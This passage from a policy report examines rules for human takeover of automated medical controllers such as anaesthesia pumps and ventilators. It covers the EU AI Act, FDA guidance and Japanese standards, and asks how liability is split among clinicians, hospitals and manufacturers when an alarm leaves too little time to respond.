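Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it sets no time limit for doing so and no test of whether they succeed. It also covers only AI. A controller that follows a simple formula written entirely by its designers, like the one in the first worked example, may not count as AI under the Act, although it can mask bleeding as effectively as any learned system. Medical device law would still apply to it.

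Japan has the most practical experience with automated anaesthesia. Its professional standards and the training its regulator requires address who may supervise the system. Training can cover the steps of a takeover, but completing a course does not prove that someone can carry them out within a given time during a real operation.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it require proof of timely takeover? |
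|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices | Recommendation | It recommends verifying that users can respond, but sets no time |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Voluntary standard | FDA cites no maximum takeover time from it |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Non-binding interpretation of a law | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on medical devices from 2 August 2028 | It requires the ability to intervene, but no timed test |
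| Japanese standards and approval | Professional guidelines and a condition of approval | It requires training, with no known timed test |

### Who answers for harm?

A rule that names a clinician as the fallback also makes that clinician an obvious person to blame when something goes wrong. Suppose hospital policy makes a nurse responsible for responding to ventilator alarms. A ventilator fails and its alarm sounds while she is helping another patient. She reaches the bed after 90 seconds, but the patient there needed help within 60.

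Negligence law varies between countries, but courts usually consider what a reasonable professional could have done in the circumstances. No reasonable nurse could have crossed the ward in time, so blaming her would be unfair and would leave the next patient at the same risk. Responsibility belongs with whoever made her the fallback. If the manufacturer told hospitals that someone must stay within reach of the bed and the hospital gave her two rooms to cover, the hospital is mainly at fault. If the hospital followed the instructions but they left too little time for anyone to respond, the manufacturer is at fault. The nurse would share the fault if she had silenced the alarm or ignored it when she was free to help.

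Resolving such a case requires a record of what happened and when. FDA recommends that devices log every mode change, clinicians' interventions and control inputs, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure. This log could show that the alarm left the nurse 60 seconds to respond, but not where the nurse was standing.

The question will become harder if controllers spread as some of their developers hope. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* says one benefit of closed-loop control is that one anaesthetist could supervise several operations from a control room, but it also says an anaesthetist must still supervise the algorithms. Those two ideas are compatible as long as the controllers fail one at a time. A network fault or a bad software update could stop three at once, and the anaesthetist could reach only one patient. She would still be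 formally responsible for all three, even though the hospital had known beforehand that she couldn't rescue them all.

Manufacturers and hospitals could settle much of this in advance by agreeing on a maximum response time. A manufacturer could state that its controller is safe only if a trained person can begin treatment within, say, three minutes of an alarm. The hospital would then have to show that it can meet that limit with its actual staffing. If it can't, it would need to add a second machine, add staff or use the device on a different patient.

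A stated response time would not help with the second anaesthetist, because no alarm sounded. He had 20 minutes to look at the pump, so he can't claim that rescue was impossible, and he bears some responsibility for not looking. But the manufacturer had reason to expect this kind of hidden deterioration, because FDA guidance has described it since 2023. If its controller tripled the dose without alerting anyone, the manufacturer shares the responsibility.
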